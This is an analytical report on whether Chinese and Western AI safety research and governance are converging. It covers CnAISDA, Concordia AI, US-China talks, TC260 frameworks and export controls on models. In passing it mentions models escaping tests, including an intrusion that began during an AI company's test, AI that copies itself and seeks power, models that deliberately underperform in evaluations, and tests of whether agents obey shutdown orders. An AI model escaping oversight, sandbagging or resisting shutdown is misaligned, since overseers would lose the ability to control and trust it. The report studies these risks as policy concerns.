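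The network debuted at a side event of the Paris summit. Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. Singer and colleagues were most surprised to see the China Center for Information Industry Development included, since this industry ministry body had little previous involvement in international AI policy. They suggest it may provide administrative support or represent industry's interests. By including all of these institutions, the government avoided choosing a winner among them.

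Canada, France and India had also built their institutes as networks, so China had several foreign models for the structure. France and India had not mentioned uncontrollable AI when they announced their institutes, but the Chinese founders returned to the catastrophic risks that had motivated the first British and American ones.

They did not copy what those institutes do. Britain's institute tests models, and it began with about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. In mid-2025, CnAISDA had no apparent staff or budget of its own, a website only in English, and a telephone number at Tsinghua. Singer and colleagues call it a "passport" to important conversations, which seems right.

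The founding document also calls for the international community to have the means to curb the distribution and operation of dangerous models. Chinese companies would find this hard to accept, because several of them publish open models. Fu's defence of open models appeared the same week.

Singer and colleagues proposed judging CnAISDA's influence at home by how seriously leaders would treat frontier safety at the World AI Conference in July 2025, and whether concrete commitments would follow. CnAISDA did better on the first measure than the second. It ran the conference's first plenary session on safety, where Huo Fupeng, an official of the state economic planner, confirmed that the network had government support. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned there that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. But the commitments CnAISDA released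 were again voluntary company pledges, and they did not define the "frontier" risks.

### Concordia AI as an intermediary

Concordia AI has taken part in almost every channel described so far. It supplied writers for both joint reports and had two people in the Singapore secretariat. It also co-wrote the Shanghai framework, belongs to TC260's safety working group, and hosts a forum during the World AI Conference. The 2026 forum featured Bengio, Xue, Zhou and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for technology, among others.

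Unlike a translated paper, an intermediary like this can explain to Chinese drafters what a foreign test measures, and warn foreign readers that a Chinese document is a draft or that "safety" in its title may mean content control. It can also find out what each side will accept before anyone writes a text. In July 2025 Concordia AI, Carnegie, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua institutes held a closed workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI.

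Fourteen months after the workshop, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. They could have had the idea without the workshop, because governments have used hotlines since the Cold War and the intrusion at Hugging Face that July had shown why they might want one. The participants met under rules that keep speakers' names secret, so outsiders can't check whether an idea from the workshop reached an official. The influence of intermediaries is often hard to trace, because they keep discussions private so that people can talk freely.

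### From China outwards

Foreigners who can't read Chinese depend on a few translators and newsletters. These include Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI, the translations at DigiChina and Geopolitechs, and Concordia AI's newsletter, which had reached its 31st numbered brief by the end of October 2026. Concordia's editors rightly select news about AI safety, so a reader abroad sees far more about deception and loss of control than a typical Chinese regulator does. But readers learn less about how small a part these subjects play in Chinese policy as a whole.

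Chinese evaluations are available abroad too. Concordia AI runs a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models, and in its report for the first quarter of 2026 it found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. After releasing a new version of the platform in July, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The new version may measure risk differently, which could explain some of the rise. There is little evidence yet that Western laboratories or regulators act on these findings. The best-documented foreign partnership is with Singapore, which has worked with the Beijing Academy on *red-teaming*, where testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

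Joint reports probably carry Chinese ideas abroad better than a platform that foreigners have to look up. The Singapore report covers ten principles for managing AI agents and, for each one, describes the rules in places that include China, the EU and the United States. Two of the principles are that people must be able to interrupt an agent and to oversee it. Beijing had issued its own policy on agents in May, two months before the report came out, so Chinese officials had something to offer foreign readers on this subject.

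Some phrases may also have moved out of China. In July 2024 several Chinese institutions published a paper, with Xue as lead drafter, that called AI safety a global public good, meaning roughly that every country benefits from it and none can provide it alone. In September participants at the third IDAIS meeting, in Venice, used the same term. The Chinese paper came first and the same circle of people was involved, so it may well have been the source. But economists have used the term for decades, and a Western participant could have suggested it.

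China's largest proposal has little to do with Western safety research. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively headquartered in Shanghai. Its stated aims were to deepen cooperation on innovation, close the gap between countries with and without AI, and coordinate governance. At a meeting focused mostly on developing countries, a vice foreign minister invited other countries to help design it. Western safety researchers have put preventing catastrophe first, but governments that lack chips and trained engineers may find Li's first two aims more urgent. The proposal could therefore attract many members without spreading much safety research.

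The same conference's action plan also supported the early launch of a UN scientific panel on AI. The panel, which China supported, published a brief on the Hugging Face intrusion in September 2026. The brief included findings about an American company's models, and a local Chinese broadcaster reported on it.

### The same few people

The number of reports and meetings gives an exaggerated idea of how many people take part. The table shows some of the overlap.

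| Person | Joint reports | Dialogues and networks | Position in Chinese policy or standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | International AI Safety Report, Singapore Consensus | Convenes IDAIS, helped to build CnAISDA | Prominent scientist whom Xi has praised in a public letter |
| Xue Lan | Singapore Consensus | Signs IDAIS statements, helped to build CnAISDA | Outside adviser to the State Council |
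| Zeng Yi | International AI Safety Report, World Internet Conference report | Helped to build CnAISDA | Member of a national AI governance committee |
| Zhou Bowen | Singapore Consensus | Speaks at Concordia AI's forum | Chairs TC260's safety working group |
| Brian Tse | Singapore Consensus | Signs IDAIS statements, hosts forums | Runs a member organisation of that working group |

The foreign participants overlap just as much. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report, sat on Singapore's steering committee and signed the Shanghai statement. Sören Mindermann, a lead writer in Singapore, was previously scientific lead of Bengio's 2025 report, and the Singapore report describes itself as a complement to Bengio's. A Chinese policy paper that agrees with all three documents is therefore agreeing with roughly one group of people, not three independent authorities.

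A small group can still matter if its members have access to people in power, as Xue and Zhou do. But the group is also fragile. Yao was born in 1946 and Fu in 1953, and they have no obvious successors. If the Chinese government decided that contact with foreigners had become a security risk, it could close most of these channels by discouraging a dozen people from taking part.

Much of what outsiders know about Chinese uptake comes from people and organisations involved in these exchanges. Concordia AI arranges dialogues and also writes the newsletter that reports their results. Karson Elmgren, a coauthor of the CnAISDA study, contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Carnegie, which published that study, helped to organise the workshop on crisis coordination. People who want Chinese and Western experts to talk have an interest in showing that the two groups share worries, because without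 shared worries the experts would have less to discuss.

This is more likely to affect what they look for than what they report. A specialist in loss of control will notice one paragraph on it in a long Chinese document and may pass over twenty pages on ideology. These writers have often published facts that weaken their case. Singer and colleagues wrote that the party's support for CnAISDA may come largely from wanting to take part in global discussions, and Concordia AI pointed out that the action plan had no body to carry it out. Claims of influence deserve more caution. Singer and colleagues argue that safety ideas that spread on their own through national institutions may last longer than rigid international agreements, but their study documents only the creation of an institution, with no evidence that any developer changed a model because of it.

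### Talks between governments

The official talks have much more power behind them than the scientists' dialogues. Trump and Xi launched an AI dialogue at their Beijing summit in May 2026, and Concordia AI's newsletter described Chinese experts as cautiously optimistic. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the first session in New York in September, according to a state television report carried by Wallstreetcn. They met during the eighth round of trade talks, and Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as calling this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, when Biden was president.

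During Xi's state visit to Washington a few days after the New York session, the two countries agreed to continue their talks. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), they would discuss the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Xinhua calls them a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so an American phrase about the safety of "super intelligence" could refer to anything from chatbots to machines that don't yet exist.

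According to etnet, Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he wanted the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and to warn each other quickly about serious incidents. The scientists' work could help with testing, because officials can't compare test results until they agree on what a test measures. But trade and finance officials lead the talks, and little is known about who would advise them. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had published a threshold for an alert, or said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. A warning may come too late if each side waits until it is certain, or not at all if neither has a threshold.

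The two governments also want different things from the talks. In October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed that they jointly discuss global rules and standards (Global Times, *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two countries could exchange testing methods despite that disagreement, since doing so commits neither to a rule.

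Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and talked for an hour, during a dispute over chips (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said hackers were using in cyberattacks (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

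No written statement from the meeting includes the military agreement, so outsiders can't tell what counts as involvement or how large an operation has to be before the promise applies. In November 2024 Biden and Xi had promised more narrowly that people would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments had put that in writing. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is more general than Bessent's. In it, Xi tells Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", wording familiar from the 2021 ethical norms.

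The November round of the AI dialogue was separate from the summit. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the two sides had set that round for 27 November, again under the trade talks, and had been working out the agenda and participants. It is not yet clear whether the meeting took place.

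## Whether shared research makes Chinese and Western AI governance more alike

The American and Chinese governments can discuss AI risk every few months and still regulate it quite differently. Their governance can become more alike at four levels: the risks officials name, the tests people run, the duties companies have, and how governments enforce those duties. This gets harder at each level. A committee can quickly add a risk to a list, but a regulator that holds back a popular product angers a company and may help its foreign competitors.

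Shared research has made Chinese and Western lists of AI risks, and some tests, more alike. It has had much less effect on duties, and outsiders can see almost no effect on enforcement.

### From lists to penalties

The EU's 2025 code of practice, which developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, lists four systemic risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. SB 53, a California law from the same year, defines catastrophic risk mostly by the same dangers. TC260's frameworks also cover them, and in the 2026 edition TC260 promises to study common guidelines for catastrophic risks.

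Chinese and Western safety tests have become more alike, partly because the tools are public. Shanghai AI Lab used British software for some of the work behind the results it published in July 2025. After they came out, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw closer agreement with American and British testers on risks and methods, according to AI Frontiers. But the lab is not a regulator. CAICT, which is closer to one, ranked loss of control fairly low in 2025 and has published little from the frontier tests it announced in 2026.

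The table compares the main rules and tests in late 2026.

| Risk | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | TC260 has named it since 2024, and Shanghai AI Lab tests for it. A May 2026 policy tells developers to improve how they stop misbehaving agents. A mandatory agent standard is in preparation | Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce it | No general federal duty. California makes large developers publish their safety policies and report serious incidents |
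| Cyber misuse | CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab test for it. The government has proposed a ban on exporting some AI tools that write malicious code | Same duties as for loss of control | Same California duties. Federal testing of models is mostly voluntary |
| Biological and chemical misuse | TC260 has named it since 2024, and Shanghai AI Lab tests for it. Developers have few specific duties | Same duties as for loss of control | Same California duties. Federal testing of models is mostly voluntary |
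| Political content | Public services must pass tests against a state list of forbidden content before launch | The law restricts harmful manipulation, not particular opinions | No general duty. The federal government wants models to be "unbiased" |

China's strictest duties are in areas where Western governments impose the fewest. Even when both sides impose duties, the triggers differ. European duties depend on how capable a model is, while China's filing requirement applies when a company offers a service to the public, so a laboratory that keeps a powerful model for its own use does not have to file. China added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law in 2025, but *AI Safety in China #23* found no new binding obligations for developers in it.

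The CAC has shown that it can hold back products. According to The Standard, Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months in 2023 while the agency finished its rules on generative AI. Those rules were mostly about content, however, and there is no comparable case of products being delayed over loss of control or biological misuse. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026.

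The Trump administration prefers a "light touch" and has repeatedly tried to stop states from passing their own AI laws. Gizmodo's *Trump Says He Discussed Standard AI Safety Guardrails With Xi* describes an idea for government review of models before release. Such a review would resemble the CAC's filing system more than anything in California, though US officials could have arrived at the idea without copying China.

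### Agreement among experts

Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree" on AI risks but frame and rank them differently. The joint statements and shared tests are good evidence that the experts largely agree on the risks. The agreement may also extend beyond scientists. When Xi spoke about safety at the World AI Conference in July 2026, a leading safety researcher joked that the remarks "could have been written by me".

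Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst, gives this account in the collection *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). He concludes that China no longer doubts the need for institutions devoted to frontier safety and is now dividing the work among them. His coauthor Alvin Wang Graylin came away from the same conference with a different impression. People close to the regulators told him that safety in practice meant security and control of information. Laboratories treated it as a compliance matter, and loss of control was barely among their priorities.

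Both can be right, because Triolo writes mostly about evaluators and governance institutes and Graylin about regulators and companies. Graylin expected proposals about loss of control to attract little support, but within two months a senior CAC official had warned about escaping models and TC260 had devoted a box in its framework to them. His point about the companies may still hold.

Tse also concedes more than it seems by distinguishing between agreeing on risks and ranking them. An agency with a fixed number of testers that prioritizes political content may never test for deception, even if all its staff think deception is dangerous.

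### One vocabulary, two aims

In 2025 Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, argued that Western researchers were imagining a convergence. He compared the safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024 with standards the CAC released three months later.

Both documents call for red-teaming. Under the standards, a developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which it should update at least monthly. The questions must cover 31 risks, and violations of "core socialist values" come first. Colville accepts that some of these risks have counterparts abroad. But a set of sample questions, partly written by an organisation that helped draft the standard, treats Uyghur cultural preservation as a threat to national unity and some academic research as a form of terrorism.

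Ten of the 17 companies contributed to the standards. Colville takes this as a sign that they understood "safety" in the pledge the same way. This is weak evidence, because large companies help write most of the standards that affect them. His evidence about the binding rules is much stronger. A company can delay keeping its promises about frontier risk, but it can't legally launch a public chatbot without filing with the CAC.

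More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. A July 2026 study by the Resilience Innovation Lab and the Strategic China Policy Group, reported by the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026), found that political requirements had increasingly entered China's technical standards for generative AI. The standards treat answers that depart from party-approved accounts as a "content security risk", so companies restrict or remove such answers before anyone sees them.

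HRIC then asked Moonshot's Kimi K3 to assess Xi Jinping. The model suggested changing the subject, though it readily assessed Donald Trump. A few questions like these show that the model censors itself, but not whether the standards, the training data or a cautious employee caused it. Another study in HRIC's report, by Meta's Oversight Board, suggests that standards are not the only cause. The Board tested ten leading models, including some from outside China, and found that they refused 34% of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries, compared with 14% for more permissive ones. Companies that never file anything with the CAC may therefore also sell models that avoid criticising Beijing.

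Chinese concern about loss of control could still be sincere, since a party that wants to control what a model says has an obvious reason to want control over what it does. Sheehan and Singer similarly describe Beijing's fear that AI could escape human, "and therefore the party's", control. Chinese and Western officials could support the same test of whether an agent obeys a shutdown order, but they would disagree about who should be able to give the order and for what reason.

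### The diplomatic explanation

Sceptics in Washington suspect that Chinese talk of AI safety is meant mainly for foreigners. The China specialist Melanie Hart said in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) that Beijing had used its talks with the Biden administration mostly to gather information about the United States, and had often sent diplomats without technical knowledge. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the two countries will need to cooperate in the long run because a terrorist with a biological weapon could threaten both. But he sees little willingness in China to make and keep strong commitments, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*.

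Official statements can't settle whether shared research makes Chinese and Western AI governance more alike. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American nonprofit that fears human extinction from AI, collects Chinese calls for global governance going back to 2023. A government would make such statements whether it meant them or only wanted a better image.

The domestic use of the TC260 framework is better evidence. TC260 released version 2.0 during China's own cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, where China presented a different plan, about spreading AI through the economy. By then the framework had already led to Chinese technical standards. Sheehan and Singer acknowledge that version 2.0 came with an English translation and that its drafters tied the series to Xi's global initiative.

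Chinese experts also wrote explanations of the framework for Chinese readers. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, called its treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes. Another explanation, on the regulator's website, referred to AI "breaking loose". The experts were explaining these risks to domestic companies in Chinese, so they were probably not just trying to impress foreigners.

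Version 3.0 is harder to classify because its drafters probably had both domestic and foreign audiences in mind. TC260 again released it during cybersecurity week, but this was also shortly before Xi's trip to Washington. Its principles recommend the new World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, as an authoritative platform. The diplomatic explanation fits CnAISDA better, since its main work so far has been to represent China abroad.

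### Evaluators inside the company or outside it

Anthropic has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. China has not taken up the idea and relies instead on duties placed on developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing.

Outside testers usually see a model when it is nearly ready for release, while someone inside the company can watch it during training and see how staff use it. The intrusion at Hugging Face began during one of OpenAI's own tests, so inspecting finished products would have come too late to prevent it.

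Outside testers in China also lack clear powers. Triolo found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab can demand access to unreleased models from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's decision. The lab develops models itself, so it would be judging its competitors.

The Chinese state may have other ways to learn what happens inside a laboratory. Graylin and colleagues describe DeepSeek as partly state-owned and report that central and local governments want shares in AI start-ups. A government that owns part of a company could learn a great deal about its models, but it would also gain from a successful release, so it would lack the independence that Anthropic's proposal requires.

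This comparison is a little unfair to China because it sets a working system against a proposal. The closest Western law is the EU's AI Act, which lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it, or appoint outside experts to do so. In this respect, China's system is closer to the EU's than to Anthropic's approach.

### Export controls as a danger and as a remedy

TC260 has listed foreign export controls as a supply-chain risk since the first edition of its framework, as the legal information service DataGuidance noted. Western security specialists also worry about interrupted supplies, but TC260 blames a foreign government's policy, one that Amodei counts as a safety measure.

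People in China's AI industry gave Graylin a practical version of the Chinese argument, which is that laboratories with too few chips spend less on testing and take shortcuts. This is plausible, but the same laboratories treat safety as a compliance burden, so they might well use extra chips to train larger models.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the aim was to keep AI under human control and prevent "non-state actors or malicious entities" from acquiring dangerous tools, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

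The draft requires a licence to export the weights, source code and other core technology of large models above certain thresholds. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists three: training with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, at least two trillion parameters, or a place among the world's leading models, which can mean ranking in the global top ten for performance, usage or one of several other measures. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) adds that the controls concern models trained on "important data", which Chinese regulators define broadly.

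The first number, 10²⁶ operations, very probably comes from the United States. Biden's 2023 executive order used it to determine which developers had to report to the government. It appeared again in a January 2025 rule on exporting model weights, which the Trump administration rescinded in May, and in California's SB 53. Nothing about the technology makes 10²⁶ a natural limit, and the ministry said it had consulted international practice.

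China adapted the computation threshold, keeping the number but changing its purpose. In Biden's order it triggered a reporting requirement, and in California it determines which developers have safety duties. In the Chinese draft it triggers an export licence requirement, as it did in a rule that Washington had already dropped. The threshold has little effect for now because, by ChinaTalk's account, no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached it, and the largest had used about a fifth as much computation. The two-trillion-parameter limit, which already covers four Chinese models including Kimi K3, will probably have more effect.

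### Open-weight models

The open release of model weights is the hardest policy difference to resolve, because nobody can take back published weights and China gains a lot from publishing them. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) points out that Xi told the July conference to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" and called for monitoring and early warning in the same speech. The day before, Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which anyone could download.

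Chinese companies have their own reasons to publish model weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* lists goodwill abroad, attention from investors and talented staff, and a shortage of chips. A company without enough chips to both serve its users and train its next model can let others run the current one. American chip controls may therefore encourage the open releases that many Western safety researchers fear.

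However, these companies do not treat openness as a fixed principle. Moonshot technicians told a visitor that their researchers preferred open models and their marketing team preferred closed ones, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel observe in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the EU and China both promote open AI and that the US government sees strategic value in it. The EU exempts developers of open models from some paperwork, but not from the duties that apply to the most capable models. The main difference is that leading American companies keep their best models closed, while several Chinese companies publish theirs. A strict international rule on open weights would therefore hurt China much more than the United States.

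The October draft suggests how Beijing might handle the problem. It would exempt technology that is already public, and open-source exports would qualify for automatic licences. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that access through an online service would also be exempt. The draft would place tighter controls on selling a model to a foreign company or installing it on foreign servers.

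The draft is most lenient about publication, where a government worried mainly about misuse would be strictest. This fits protecting Chinese technology better than preventing catastrophe, and ChinaTalk groups the controls on frontier models with intellectual property for similar reasons. The exemption for public technology also gives companies a reason to hurry to release large models before the rules take effect. The ministry's safety argument is more convincing for the items it wants to ban outright, which include AI that writes and disguises malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure (Akin, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions*, 2026).

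The government has already introduced interim registration. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered open releases and overseas licences. Registration may give officials notice before a powerful model becomes public. It could later become a safety check, but these reports don't show that anyone has to test the model first. In early December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the wider controls as a proposal.

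Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that China may introduce tiered rules for open-weight models. This would be close to what Tse and colleagues recommend and what many Western researchers want. But the two sides would still have to agree on where the dangerous tier begins, and each would know which country's companies a strict threshold would hurt.

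### Warnings that feed rivalry

Competitors can also learn from safety research what is possible. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public to stop hackers from exploiting it. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, treated the model as a threat to China, but Z.AI saw it as a standard to match and made the same capability a selling point. HRIC notes that in July 2026 the company claimed its own model was as good as Mythos at finding security flaws.

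TC260 makes a related argument in its 2026 framework, warning that uneven AI development is upsetting the balance of cybersecurity capabilities. On this view, falling behind technically is a safety risk for a country. China could respond by asking for access to foreign defensive tools or by building equally powerful models of its own.

Washington reacts to Chinese progress in much the same way. The White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable by training Kimi K3 on Fable's output. According to Semafor's *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate*, the United States then threatened sanctions against Chinese AI companies and Beijing promised to retaliate. Seven senators called for scrutiny of Chinese models, citing the programme that had removed Huawei equipment from American networks, according to an article on Lawfare.

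The US Commerce Department also banned Fable 5, an American model, and then reversed the ban. Another Lawfare article argues that users abroad lost trust as a result. A Japanese laboratory began to advertise its own model as free from export-control risk.

Rivalry can make rules more alike. By late 2026 both governments had tried to control the movement of advanced models across borders, citing national security. Shipan and Volden would call this competition. This convergence in duties comes from mistrust and makes joint testing harder. For example, a Chinese laboratory that needs a licence to send weights abroad will have more difficulty letting a British institute examine them.

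### What common events can explain

Much of the recent similarity can be explained without borrowing. Both governments heard about Mythos at the same time, and ChinaTalk said before the May summit that it had put AI safety "back on the bilateral agenda". After the intrusion at Hugging Face, a competent regulator in any country would have thought about agents that break out of tests. These events probably explain most of the new official attention to escaping agents and automated cyberattacks.

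Incidents explain much less of the earlier similarity. In 2024, TC260 described AI that copies itself and seeks power, though no such incident had occurred. It also borrowed wording on weapons from Biden's executive order in the same document. A Chinese expert told China Daily that version 2.0 was "further aligning with international norms", so some of the alignment was deliberate. Events seem to have determined when officials took a risk seriously, while the categories, wording and numbers often came from foreign texts.

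Arbitrary details such as the 10²⁶ limit help separate the two explanations, because two committees responding independently to the same accident are unlikely to choose the same threshold.

A stronger test would be whether the framework uses research that never became news. TC260 will probably publish version 4.0 in September 2027. Before then, someone could list the previous year's main Western findings and mark which were linked to a public incident, which were covered by newspapers, and which appeared only in technical papers. The list should also include accidents inside China that Western researchers had not studied. If events drive the framework, version 4.0 should include the accidents but not the obscure findings. If the drafters read Western research, some of the obscure findings should appear too, and details found only in the papers would be stronger evidence. Box One's claim about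 models that deliberately do badly in tests is close to such a case, but newspapers had covered that research.

It would be even more informative to see whether Chinese standards change when Western researchers revise their results. If a Western laboratory withdrew a finding and TC260 then dropped the matching warning, a shared event such as an accident could hardly explain the change. The United States had abandoned both Biden's order and the January 2025 export rule by the time the commerce ministry proposed the 10²⁶ threshold. But California still uses the number, so the ministry may have been following current American practice rather than copying an abandoned rule.
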